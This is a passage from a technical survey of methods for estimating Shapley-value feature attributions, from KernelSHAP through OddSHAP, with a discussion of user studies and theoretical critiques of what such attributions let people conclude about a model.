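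*On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) proves that this estimate is biased. Its counterexample has three features, with Δ equal to 1 if at least two of them are known and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, each feature's contribution is 1/3. Revealing a feature changes Δ only when exactly one of the other two is known, so eᵢ(q) = 2q(1 − q). This equals 0, 1/2 and 0 at q = 0, 1/2 and 1, so the estimate, which is the average of these values, is 1/6, half the true contribution.

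The error comes from giving the two endpoints as much weight as the middle, so drawing more subsets at the same three points doesn't reduce it. The error shrinks as points are added. With Q points, the expected estimate in this example is too low by a fraction 1/(Q − 1), or 1% for 101 points. A better rule for numerical integration also reduces the error. The trapezoidal rule, which Mitchell and colleagues used according to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, halves the weight of the endpoints and gives 1/4 with three points. Simpson's rule gives exactly 1/3, because eᵢ is quadratic here. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines Simpson's rule with stratification by subset size at each value of q, and tests this on three data sets, one with 121 features.

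Choosing q at random removes the bias, but Pollmann and Staudacher prove that this is the same as choosing the subset size at random, so q is unnecessary. They also compare stratifying by intervals of q with stratifying by subset size. Stratifying by size never has the higher variance, as long as each size gets close to its expected number of draws.

### One score for every feature

The methods so far estimate differences between two values of Δ. If we collect the terms of the subset formula differently, each Δ(S) appears on its own:

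φᵢ = the sum over S with i of [ (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n! ] · Δ(S) − the sum over S without i of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] · Δ(S)

Every subset now appears in every feature's formula, with a plus sign if it contains the feature and a minus sign if it doesn't. One evaluation therefore updates all n estimates. Researchers call this *maximum sample reuse*, or MSR.

The price is more noise. With two features, the formula becomes

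φ₁ = Δ(N)/2 + [Δ({1}) − Δ({2})]/2.

For (1 OR 1), Δ is 1/4 for each of the three nonempty subsets. Suppose we know Δ(N) and evaluate {1} or {2} at random. The estimate of φ₁ is then 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8 or 1/8 − 1/4 = −1/8. Its mean is correct, 1/8, but half the time it has the wrong sign. When we sample an ordering, we compare subsets that differ in one feature, so any part of Δ they share cancels. Here the shared 1/4 stays in the estimate until enough draws of the other subset offset it.

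Evaluating {1} and {2} together cancels the 1/4 and gives exactly 1/8. This is paired sampling again, applied to subsets: each sampled subset is paired with its *complement*, the set of all the features it leaves out.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP in 2017, also uses each score for every feature, but it obtains the contributions by regression. It looks for the additive function that best matches Δ. Such a function assigns each feature a number and predicts Δ(S) by adding up the numbers of the features in S. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, write the problem as follows: choose φ₁, …, φₙ to minimise

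the sum over S of μ(S) · [ Δ(S) − the sum of φⱼ over j in S ]²,

subject to φ₁ + … + φₙ = Δ(N), with the weights

μ(S) = 1 / C(n − 2, s − 1).

The sum runs over all subsets except the empty set and N. As before, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b features from a. With ten features, a subset of size 1 or 9 has weight 1, and a subset of size 5 has weight 1/70.

For (1 OR 1), both remaining subsets have weight 1, so we minimise (1/4 − φ₁)² + (1/4 − φ₂)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ = 1/4. The solution is φ₁ = φ₂ = 1/8. These coefficients are the exact Shapley values, even though the additive function fits badly, predicting 1/8 for both subsets when Δ is 1/4.

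This is true for every Δ, as Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988, and the weights are what makes it true. Take the best fit and move a tiny amount from φⱼ to φᵢ. The total stays the same, and the predictions change only for subsets that contain one of the two features but not the other. At the minimum, the weighted errors for subsets with i alone must balance those for subsets with j alone. Now match each subset T ∪ {i} with T ∪ {j}, where T contains neither. The predictions for the features in T cancel, which leaves

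the sum over T of μ(T ∪ {i}) · [ Δ(T ∪ {i}) − Δ(T ∪ {j}) − (φᵢ − φⱼ) ] = 0.

There are C(n − 2, t) sets T with t features, and each has weight 1/C(n − 2, t), so every size counts equally. The difference φᵢ − φⱼ is therefore the average of Δ(T ∪ {i}) − Δ(T ∪ {j}), taken first within each size and then over the n − 1 sizes. The Shapley values have the same difference. In the subset formulas for i and j, the two weights that belong to T add up to

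t! (n − t − 1)! / n! + (t + 1)! (n − t − 2)! / n! = 1 / [ (n − 1) · C(n − 2, t) ].

Since the fitted numbers and the Shapley values agree on every difference and on the total, they are identical.

In practice, KernelSHAP evaluates only a random sample of subsets and solves the same regression on those. If it draws S with probability p(S), it gives S the weight μ(S)/p(S). The original version draws subsets in proportion to μ, so all the sampled subsets get equal weight. The method needs only slightly more subsets than there are features. The constraint guarantees that the estimated contributions add up to Δ(N). If Δ is additive, any sample that determines the coefficients gives the exact answer, so all of the error comes from the part of Δ that isn't additive.

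Covert and Lee (2021) added paired sampling to KernelSHAP. According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, this made it converge about ten times as fast.

### Leverage scores

The *leverage score* of a subset measures how strongly the regression's fit depends on the value observed for that subset. Sampling in proportion to these scores is a standard way to approximate a large regression with a small one. Musco and Witter (2025) showed that, in this problem, a subset of s of the n features has a score of 1/C(n, s). Since there are C(n, s) subsets of size s, this sampling makes every size equally likely.

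KernelSHAP's original rule draws a subset size s with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), where n is the number of features. With 100 features, it draws subsets of size 1 about 25 times as often as subsets of size 50. *LeverageSHAP*, Musco and Witter's version, uses more of its evaluations on medium-sized subsets than KernelSHAP does.

Its guarantee concerns the quality of the fit. Let R be the smallest possible weighted squared error, which the exact contributions achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the contributions estimated from

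m = O( n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) )

subsets have a weighted squared error of at most (1 + ε)R. (The restatement by Fumagalli and colleagues omits the factor 1 + ε, without which the estimate would have to be exact.) The bound also limits the errors in the contributions. The weighted squared distance between two additive functions with the same total is n − 1 times the squared distance between their coefficients, so the squared errors of the contributions add up to at most εR/(n − 1).

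The number of subsets grows only slightly faster than n, but the guarantee is relative to R, which a user doesn't know in advance. R and the errors are small for a nearly additive model, but the same number of subsets gives a much weaker guarantee if the model has strong interactions.

### Correcting a stand-in

The error that remains depends on how well a simple function matches Δ. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) use a more flexible function and then correct for its mistakes. Suppose that h is a function of subsets whose Shapley values are easy to compute. By additivity,

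φᵢ(Δ) = φᵢ(h) + φᵢ(Δ − h).

We compute the first term exactly and estimate the second by sampling. If h is close to Δ, the differences Δ − h are small, and so is the noise in their average.

The simplest stand-in is a constant, whose Shapley values are zero. In the example where the MSR estimate was either 3/8 or −1/8, subtracting 1/4 from Δ makes both sampled values 0, and the estimate is 1/8 whichever subset we draw. Witter and colleagues' method, *RegressionMSR*, instead fits boosted decision trees, whose inputs are n yes/no variables that record which features are known. TreeSHAP, the fast exact algorithm for trees, then computes φᵢ(h). The trees never match Δ perfectly, so without the correction the estimates would converge to the trees' Shapley values instead of Δ's.

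Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that this approach also covers most of the other estimators. Weighted averages, stratified averages and regressions all have a leading error term of the same form, which depends only on the rule for sampling subsets and on a stand-in h. Plain MSR uses h = 0, while KernelSHAP and stratified sampling determine h implicitly. The remaining error is comparatively small once the number of subsets exceeds n times a power of log n. Their estimator, EASE, uses some of its model evaluations for a trial run, whose results determine both h and the sampling rule. In their experiments, EASE had lower errors than existing methods for the same number of evaluations.

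### PolySHAP

PolySHAP improves the stand-in by adding interactions to KernelSHAP's regression. It fits a number for each feature and a number φ_T for each chosen set T of two or more features. The prediction for S includes φ_T only if S contains all of T. PolySHAP then uses the equal-share rule from 2010 to split each φ_T among the features in T, and adds feature i's share to φᵢ.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the result remains exact when the regression uses all subsets, no matter which interactions it includes. Leaving out an important interaction makes the estimates noisier, but they still converge to the correct values.

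The number of coefficients limits the order of the interactions one can fit. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a third-order fit has 1,350 coefficients and needs more evaluations than that. With 100 features, it has 166,750 coefficients. The regression also becomes slow, because its running time grows with the square of the number of coefficients. A compromise is to include only some of the triples.

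Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimators on 15 explanation problems with 8 to 101 features, using 30 instances of each. The models were random forests for tabular data, neural networks for images divided into 9 to 16 regions, and a small language model that classified 14-token excerpts from film reviews. Budgets ranged from just above n evaluations to 20,000, or to 2ⁿ if that was fewer. They computed exact values with TreeSHAP for the forests and by evaluating every subset for the other models.

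Without pairing, the error fell each time the regression included a higher order of interactions, but with pairing, the second-order fit was no better than KernelSHAP. The paper proves that the two methods return exactly the same contributions if every subset comes with its complement and there are enough evaluations for the second-order fit. Paired KernelSHAP therefore accounts for all pairwise interactions without estimating any of them, and it needs only about n evaluations to start, instead of n²/2.

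In practice, PolySHAP therefore helps only once it includes triples of features. Including them gave the lowest errors on five of the smaller tables, with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, only a few triples fitted into the budget and the improvement was modest. RegressionMSR did about as well overall, but its stand-in for the model is made of trees, which suits this comparison because every tabular model in it was also built from trees. RegressionMSR did poorly on one of the two synthetic problems.

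### Only the odd part matters

The equivalence between pairing and a second-order fit has a simple explanation. Any function of subsets splits into two parts. Writing Sᶜ for the complement of S,

odd part: [Δ(S) − Δ(Sᶜ)] / 2

even part: [Δ(S) + Δ(Sᶜ)] / 2

The odd part changes sign when we swap S for its complement, and the even part stays the same. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the Shapley value depends only on the odd part.

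We can see why by comparing an ordering with its reverse. If P is the set of features before i in the first ordering, revealing i changes the even part from its value at P to its value at P ∪ {i}. In the reverse ordering, i comes after the complement of P ∪ {i}, and revealing it produces the complement of P. Because the even part has the same value for a set and its complement, the second change is the negative of the first. The two cancel, so the even part contributes nothing to any feature's average.

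For (1 OR 1), the split looks like this:

| Known values | Δ | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1/8 | 1/8 |
| First | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The odd part is additive because it rises by 1/8 with each value revealed, and all of the redundancy between the two values is in the even part. The odd part of any pairwise interaction is also additive. If "S contains both i and j" and "Sᶜ contains both" each count as 1 when true and 0 when false, the first minus the second equals the number of the two features in S, minus 1, which is additive. An additive fit to the odd part, such as paired KernelSHAP, therefore captures pairwise interactions completely.

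Fumagalli and colleagues replace PolySHAP's interaction terms with *Fourier* terms. The Fourier term for a set T is +1 if S contains an even number of T's features, and −1 if it contains an odd number. Swapping S for its complement changes the term's sign if T has an odd number of features, and leaves it unchanged if T has an even number. The first kind of term is odd and the second is even. We can leave out the even terms, including all those for pairs and sets of four. This also proves a conjecture from the PolySHAP paper that, with paired sampling, a fit of any odd order gives the same contributions as a fit of the next order up, as with orders 3 and 4.

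Even so, 100 features have 161,700 triples. *OddSHAP*, the new estimator, selects among them in three steps:

1. Evaluate random subsets together with their complements.
2. Fit boosted trees to the results and read off the largest odd Fourier terms.
3. Run the regression on the n single features plus the selected terms, with about one term for every ten evaluations.

If there are fewer than 10n evaluations, it skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

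### How large the savings are

The OddSHAP benchmark covers 30 predictions for each of eight problems, which have 14 to 101 features, at budgets of up to 20,000 evaluations. The table below shows average squared errors at roughly 100 evaluations per feature, in units of 0.00001. The problems use different scales, so errors are comparable only within a column. Each method's rank among the 11 methods is averaged over the problems on which it could run.

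| Method | Film reviews (14 features) | Cancer (30) | Synthetic CG60 (60) | Health survey (79) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSR | 75 | 2,200 | 210 | 4,700 | 7.75 |
| Whole orderings | 62 | 11 | 14 | 350 | 5.62 |
| Boosted trees, uncorrected | 36 | 42 | 29 | 70 | 5.00 |
| LeverageSHAP | 7.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 62 | 3.25 |
| PolySHAP with triples | 8.0 | 4.0 | – | – | 3.25 |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 30 | 7.6 | 24 | 2.62 |
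| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 5.8 | 1.50 |

MSR does worse than whole orderings in every column, so reusing scores isn't enough on its own. Methods that combine reuse with regression do better. LeverageSHAP's squared error is 3 to 8 times lower than that of whole orderings, and OddSHAP's is 13 to 60 times lower. The squared error of sampled orderings is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so they would need about 60 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP on the health survey.

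RegressionMSR is slightly more accurate than OddSHAP on the film reviews, although it is worse than whole orderings on the cancer data. *FFD-RD*, a 2025 method that assumes there are no interactions among five or more features, has an error of 0.064 on the cancer data, well below OddSHAP's 0.42, but its error on the film reviews is 160. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among five or more features hardly matter in their tree models but are important in neural networks.

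The data tables in this benchmark again come with tree models, which probably helps OddSHAP too, since it uses trees to select its interactions. Each evaluation on a table averages over 50 background rows, so 5,864 evaluations for the health survey would take about 293,000 calls to a model of unknown structure. OddSHAP's own running time also grows with the cube of the number of evaluations unless the number of interactions is capped. At 10,000 evaluations, the recommended setting of one term per ten evaluations reduced the squared error at least sixfold compared with LeverageSHAP, but with too many interactions the regression started to fit noise.

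### When pairing doesn't help

Paired sampling evaluates a subset S and its complement Sᶜ, whereas an unpaired method could use the same two evaluations on unrelated subsets. If Δ(Sᶜ) is predictable from Δ(S), the second evaluation is wasted. In the extreme case, the function is odd, so Δ(Sᶜ) always equals −Δ(S).

*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) derives when pairing reduces or increases the error of MSR-type estimators. Pairing lowers the expected squared error if Δ(S) · Δ(Sᶜ) is positive on average over the sampled subsets, as it always is when Δ never changes sign. If the product is sufficiently negative, pairing increases the error. The paper's experiments agreed with both predictions. In OddSHAP's benchmark, unpaired sampling was worse on every data set, but the paper also warns that pairing is not guaranteed to help in general, because it halves the number of independent observations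 in the regression.

Li and colleagues' own method, Adalina, uses the simplest stand-in, a constant. The best constant is the average of Δ over the sampled subsets, which the algorithm estimates as it goes along. It stores only a few numbers per feature. To keep the combined error (the square root of the summed squares) below ε with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of evaluations that grows like

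n log(1/δ) / ε².

The earlier bound for whole orderings required about n log n orderings for this kind of guarantee, and each ordering takes n + 1 evaluations, so the total grew in proportion to n² log n. The number of evaluations now grows in proportion to n, but the constants are large. Even without the adaptive step, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 1.7 million evaluations for 100 features, a combined error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, if Δ stays between −1 and 1.

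In tests on small tree ensembles for 12 data sets with 32 to 3,072 features, Adalina did consistently well for other ways of weighting the subsets, but for the Shapley value an unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes significantly better. This is probably because that version subtracts an amount that grows with the number of known features. If most features push the score in the same direction, this amount approximates the score better than a constant does.

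### Attribution over many tokens

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and explaining its output means treating each token as a feature. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of tokens and about 166 million triples, too many for a regression to include them all. At one second per model call, even 100 evaluations per token would take about 28 hours.

SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) and ProxySPEX (Butler and colleagues, 2025) deal with this by assuming that Δ is *sparse*, meaning that a small number of Fourier terms account for most of it. These terms don't have to be known in advance. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the evaluated subsets and extracts the large terms from the trees. OddSHAP reuses this selection step. Sparsity allows interactions among many tokens, as long as few of those interactions are large. This is a more plausible assumption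 for a neural network than the one behind FFD-RD, which excludes all interactions among more than a certain number of tokens.

Fumagalli and colleagues report that ProxySPEX is more accurate than KernelSHAP below about five evaluations per feature, or 5,000 evaluations for 1,000 tokens, and that the two are comparable above that. The uncorrected trees in the table above are equivalent to ProxySPEX with every Fourier term kept. At about 100 evaluations per token, their squared error on the film reviews is nearly five times that of LeverageSHAP. When there are enough evaluations for a regression, using the trees to choose interactions, or correcting them by sampling, is better than relying on their Shapley values directly.

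Those film reviews have only 14 tokens, so Fumagalli and colleagues could evaluate all 16,384 subsets and compute the exact contributions. With 1,000 tokens, the exact contributions are not available for comparison. One can still check how well the fitted function predicts the model's score on new subsets, but this test is indirect, because a function that misses the even part of Δ can predict poorly and still give the right contributions.

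## What the contributions tell a person about the model

To find out whether the contributions help people understand the model, researchers have to show people the contributions and measure what they can do with them. A better estimator brings the contributions closer to their exact values, and artificial data with a known rule can show whether explanations follow the model, but neither measures people's understanding.

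### The student experiment

For their 2013 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested whether feature contributions helped 122 computer science students predict a model's output. Each student saw seven examples with the model's predictions, tried to work out what the model was doing, and then predicted its output for four new inputs. They had eight minutes, a pencil and some paper. They then repeated the task with a second set, this time also seeing the contribution of every feature value in the seven examples.

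In one of the two tasks, the number of times a cricket chirps per minute depends on the temperature but not on the cricket's length or the humidity. In the other, the percentage of insects killed depends on the type and amount of insecticide but not on the temperature. Nobody told the students about these relationships.

In one variant of the experiment, 56 first-year students did the same task twice, first without contributions and then with them. In the other, 52 first-years and 14 fourth-years with data mining experience did one task without contributions and then the other with them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' errors on each new input, with low ranks for small errors, so that a few wild guesses couldn't dominate the result.

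| Students | Task | Average rank without contributions | With contributions | p-value | Students per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-years, same task twice | Crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 28 |
| First-years, same task twice | Insecticide | 29.50 | 26.50 | 0.00023 | 28 |
| First-years, different tasks | Crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 | 0.0000064 | 26 |
| First-years, different tasks | Insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 | 0.015 | 26 |
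| Fourth-years, different tasks | Crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 | 0.049 | 7 |
| Fourth-years, different tasks | Insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 | 0.012 | 7 |

The students did better with contributions in all six comparisons. (In five rows the two ranks add up to twice the number in the last column, but 7.75 and 6.62 don't, so one of them is probably a misprint.)

The main weakness is that the contributions always came with the second set. The students switched tasks, so they can't simply have remembered the first one, but they could still have got better at this kind of puzzle. Štrumbelj and Kononenko acknowledge this and think it unlikely, because the tasks were simple and the session short. A third group that did both sets without contributions would have shown whether practice alone improved the results.

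The p-values also look too small. With 28 pairs, the Wilcoxon test they used can't give a value below about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The p-value in the first row is lower than that, which suggests that they counted each student's four answers as separate observations, even though answers from the same student aren't independent. This hardly matters for the large differences among the first-years on the cricket task, but it leaves little evidence about the fourth-years.

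The materials suggest how the contributions helped. In the cricket task, length and humidity contribute 0 in all seven examples, and temperature always contributes the prediction minus 112. A student who notices the zeros has only one variable left to think about. In the insecticide task, two features matter, and the first-years improved less. So the experiment mostly supports the modest claim that contributions help people see which inputs a simple model uses. It doesn't test the advantage of removing every subset of features, because for a linear model like the cricket one, removing single features gives the same contributions.

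### Later user studies

Newer studies separate practice from explanation more carefully. *CoAX* (2026) asked 335 people to predict a model's decisions about wine quality, income or forest cover. Each person saw either no explanations, the importance of each feature, or signed attributions throughout, so practice with one kind of explanation couldn't improve anyone's results with another. However, random assignment put only about one person in seven into the group without explanations. The study also excluded another 165 people after a comprehension test, so its results cover people who can read the explanation charts, but not everyone who might be given one.

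The experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) bears on how much computation a more accurate explanation justifies. Participants used heatmaps to predict how a model would classify time series. The heatmaps overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the series that determined the answer. The researchers designed them to resemble feature attributions, so the study separates the effect of errors in an explanation from the quirks of any one method.

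Predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing when that output is wrong, and the student experiment measured only the first. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who saw a clear model with few features predicted its output better but were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. They also cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that SHAP helped users judge whether a prediction was correct.

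In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), participants study charts of feature contributions to learn how a model predicts demand for bikes, then answer eight questions about the model and eight about its errors. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares several versions of the Shapley value with no explanation, and records accuracy, confidence and time. It can therefore detect explanations that make people more confident without improving their decisions.

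User ratings are weaker evidence, because someone can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the model. In a preliminary study, *ContextualSHAP* (2025), the average clarity rating in one group was 1.55 for SHAP charts alone, 2.64 with a generic text and 3.28 with a text written for the context. People with domain expertise could read the charts without help and preferred short output. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a review which found that user studies often give inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance, so an improvement in one may not carry over to the others.

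### Approval by doctors

Štrumbelj and Kononenko expected explanations to make predictions easier to understand and trust, which they considered crucial in medicine. With colleagues in Ljubljana, they used their method to explain predictions of whether breast cancer would return, and oncologists approved of the explanations.

This approval is evidence that specialists can read the contributions and find them plausible, but not that the contributions help them make better decisions. The naive Bayes model of the Titanic gives the woman in third class a prediction that is far too high, yet its explanation agrees with what is commonly known about the disaster. A doctor could likewise approve of an explanation because it fits medical knowledge, even if the prediction is wrong. Testing whether contributions improve decisions would require giving doctors a mixture of right and wrong predictions,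 with and without contributions, and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch.

Kumar and colleagues describe what can happen without such a test. Managers at one company immediately judged a model useful because its highly weighted features matched their intuitions about the business. When some features didn't match, a data scientist reminded them that models use complex mathematics to find things people may not understand. If people reason this way, any list of features counts in the model's favour.

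### What a positive contribution permits a user to conclude

The easiest mistake is to read a positive contribution as advice. Kumar and colleagues give the model

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²,

where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0. A person with x = 1 has a score of 2, so the contribution of x is +2. Since 1 is above the average value of x, this person might conclude that raising x further would raise the score. But the score is already at its maximum, and any change would lower it.

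The contribution is still correct, because it explains why the score is 2 and not the average, 0. Kumar and colleagues object that people usually want a different comparison. There may be nobody with the average score, for example when a classifier returns only 0 or 1. And somebody who was refused a loan would rather know how they differ from a person who got one.

A user can choose another person as the reference, and the contributions then add up to the difference between the two people's scores. They still don't give the effect of changing a single feature. For example, if the model computes x OR y and we compare the input (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), each value contributes 1/2, but changing either one to 0 on its own has no effect.

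Kumar and colleagues also argue that dividing a prediction among all its causes conflicts with how people select explanations. They take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which beetles grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary.

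The Shapley value and Lipton's account conflict less than they seem to. The rule can be written as T AND (M₁ OR M₂), with both values of each feature equally likely. When all three features are 1, the Shapley values are 11/24 for the temperature and 1/12 for each mutation, so the temperature gets more than five times as much as either mutation. Removing one feature at a time gives 1/2 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation, which agrees completely with Lipton. The Shapley value also credits the mutations because they raise the expected score when we know less about the beetle. Whether to mention them depends on what the user wants to know.

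### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, the problem illustrated by the curved function above exists at every instance and for every possible contribution.

Suppose two models each use a single feature, x, which is uniform on [0, 1]. Model A's score rises in a straight line from 0.2 at x = 0 to 0.8 at x = 0.75, then falls in a straight line to 0.2 at x = 1. Model B is its mirror image, with the peak at x = 0.25. At x = 0.5, both models have a score of 0.6. Both have an average score of 0.5, so the contribution of x is +0.1 in each case. But increasing x slightly raises A's score and lowers B's, so a user can't tell from the +0.1 which model they have.

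The theorem covers any question about how the score changes when one feature moves within some distance of its actual value. It requires that:

- The method is *complete*, which is another name for efficiency, and *linear*, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function. The Shapley value is both with independent replacement.
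- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the instance, and at least some of the background values lie outside the distance in question.
- The possible models include every function that behaves in the specified way near the instance and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Typical neural networks satisfy this, and linear models don't.
- The user answers from the contributions alone.

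A user may want to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Under these conditions, the chance of recognising a rising model and the chance of recognising a falling one, each measured for the least favourable model of its kind, add up to at most 1. Flipping a coin also gives a total of 1.

This concerns the least favourable models, so contributions could still be informative about most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at a simple family that includes f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the instance x = 1 and a background with mean 0 and variance 3/4, the contribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a is between 1/2 and 4, as it is for about 31% of the models, the contribution is negative although the score is rising.

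They also trained small neural networks on five tables of data and three sets of images. For each feature, they tested whether the contribution predicted if the average score was higher just above the feature's value or just below it, within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP performed close to chance in almost all of these tests, and also in tests of whether the model was sensitive to a feature. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of the instance, such as the slope of the score, sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images.

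The theorem limits only what one can infer from a Shapley value about the model's behaviour near the instance. The value is based on a comparison of the instance with the whole background, so it unsurprisingly fails to show how small changes affect the prediction. Some summaries overstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but the Shapley value does satisfy its axioms.

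With independent replacement, a nonzero exact contribution proves that the model uses the feature somewhere. One nonzero draw of the sampling algorithm is enough, because the two inputs it compares differ only in that feature. A contribution of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, since positive and negative effects can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials where researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which isn't a valid inference in general.

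For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs. Suppose that the score can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 can change the score by 0.01 or more. We only need to try increases of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the score changes by 0.01 or more anywhere in the range, at least one of these five inputs must give a score different from the original. The number of model calls needed rises steeply when several features can change together. With ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of detecting an effect of this size takes about 20,000 calls.

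### Irrelevant features with large contributions

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) use a different idea of an explanation. They call a set of features *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no feature can be removed without making it insufficient, and *irrelevant* otherwise. In (1 OR 1), each value is sufficient alone, so both features are relevant.

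One of their classifiers has four binary features. It returns 1 if A₄ is 1 and exactly two of A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), it returns 0. The first three values guarantee this, because all three are 1 and the classifier requires exactly two. If any of them is unknown, it could be 0, and the answer could then be 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {A₁, A₂, A₃}, and A₄ is irrelevant.

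We can compute the Shapley value of A₄ from the expected score for class 1, with a uniform background:

| Known values among A₁, A₂, A₃ | A₄ unknown | A₄ known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row counts equally, so the Shapley value is the average of the four changes, 11/64 or about +0.17. All four contributions must add up to −3/16, which leaves −23/192, or about −0.12, for each of the three relevant features. The irrelevant feature therefore has the largest contribution in absolute value.

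Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, and conclude that Shapley values can mislead people in high-risk uses. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also gives cases of the opposite error, where a relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0. These proofs show that the problem exists, but not how often it occurs in classifiers trained on real data.

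The score of 11/64 can be defended as a measure of A₄'s effect when other values may be unknown. Learning that A₄ is 1 doubles the chance of class 1 from 3/16 to 3/8, so A₄ = 1 counts against the prediction of 0 until the other three values are known. A chart that shows signs would present it as evidence against the predicted class, and only a user who sorts by absolute size would take it for the main reason. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects this defence, arguing that an irrelevant feature plays no role in either setting or changing the prediction. That is true as long as all the other values are known, but the Shapley value is designed to include cases where they aren't, which is how it detects the redundancy in (1 OR 1).

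Single-feature removal assigns 0 to every irrelevant feature here, because changing such a feature alone can't change the class. It assigns −1/2 to each of the first three features and 0 to A₄. But it can also assign 0 to relevant features, as it did for (1 OR 1).

A later proposal keeps Shapley's way of dividing credit but replaces Δ(S) with a function that is 1 if the values in S guarantee the predicted class and 0 if they don't. For (1, 1, 1, 1), this gives 1/3 to each of A₁, A₂ and A₃ and 0 to A₄. For (1 OR 1), it gives 1/2 to each value. Every relevant feature now has a positive contribution, and every irrelevant feature has zero.

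With the new function, the contributions always add up to 1, so they no longer measure how far the score moved, and none of them can be negative. Checking that a set is sufficient requires ruling out every exception among the possible inputs, which sampling can't do. The new function suits someone who needs to know which values guarantee a decision, but it isn't a better measure of the effect on a probability.

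### When sampling noise changes the order

Many users look only at the order of the features, and sampling can get the order wrong even when every estimate is fairly accurate. Suppose that two features have exact contributions of 0.06 and 0.05, that a draw for either has a variance of 0.1, and that we take 1,000 separate draws for each. Both estimates will be within 0.026 of the exact value 99% of the time. But the difference between them has a standard deviation of

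√(0.1/1,000 + 0.1/1,000) = 0.014,

which is larger than the true difference of 0.01. The features come out in the wrong order about 24% of the time. With 10,000 draws each, this happens about 1.3% of the time.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a way to test a ranking of features after sampling. Their procedure compares the highest-ranked feature with each of the others, allowing for the fact that it was chosen because its estimate was the highest. If its estimate is significantly higher than all the others, the procedure certifies its rank and moves on to the second feature. It stops at the first feature that fails. The chance that any certified rank is wrong is at most α, a level the user picks in advance, provided that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with known variances.

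The experiments covered 30 predictions from each of five data sets, and each explanation was repeated 50 times. The share of runs with a mistake never exceeded α. However, the procedure often certified very little. On a data set about credit in Germany, with α = 0.05, it couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

A user who needs a firmer order can estimate how many more draws to take. For two features with an observed difference d and variances σᵢ² and σⱼ², Goldwasser and Hooker give the number of draws per feature as

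m = z² (σᵢ² + σⱼ²) / d²,

where z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. In the example above, this is 3.84 × 0.2 / 0.0001, or about 7,700. Halving the difference would quadruple the number. Even if the observed difference is exactly right, a new sample of this size has only about an even chance of passing the test, because its own estimate may come out slightly lower. They suggest adding a margin of, say, 10%.

Adding draws until the test separates two features isn't valid, because each new attempt is another chance for noise to make the test succeed. The algorithm *StableSHAP* avoids this. When it can't separate two features, it discards their draws and samples both again. It uses few draws on features whose rank is clear. In one explanation of a prediction about income, marital status was so far ahead of the other features that its initial 100 draws were enough. The adaptive sampling of 2013 would give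 more draws to any feature with a high variance, even if its rank was clear.

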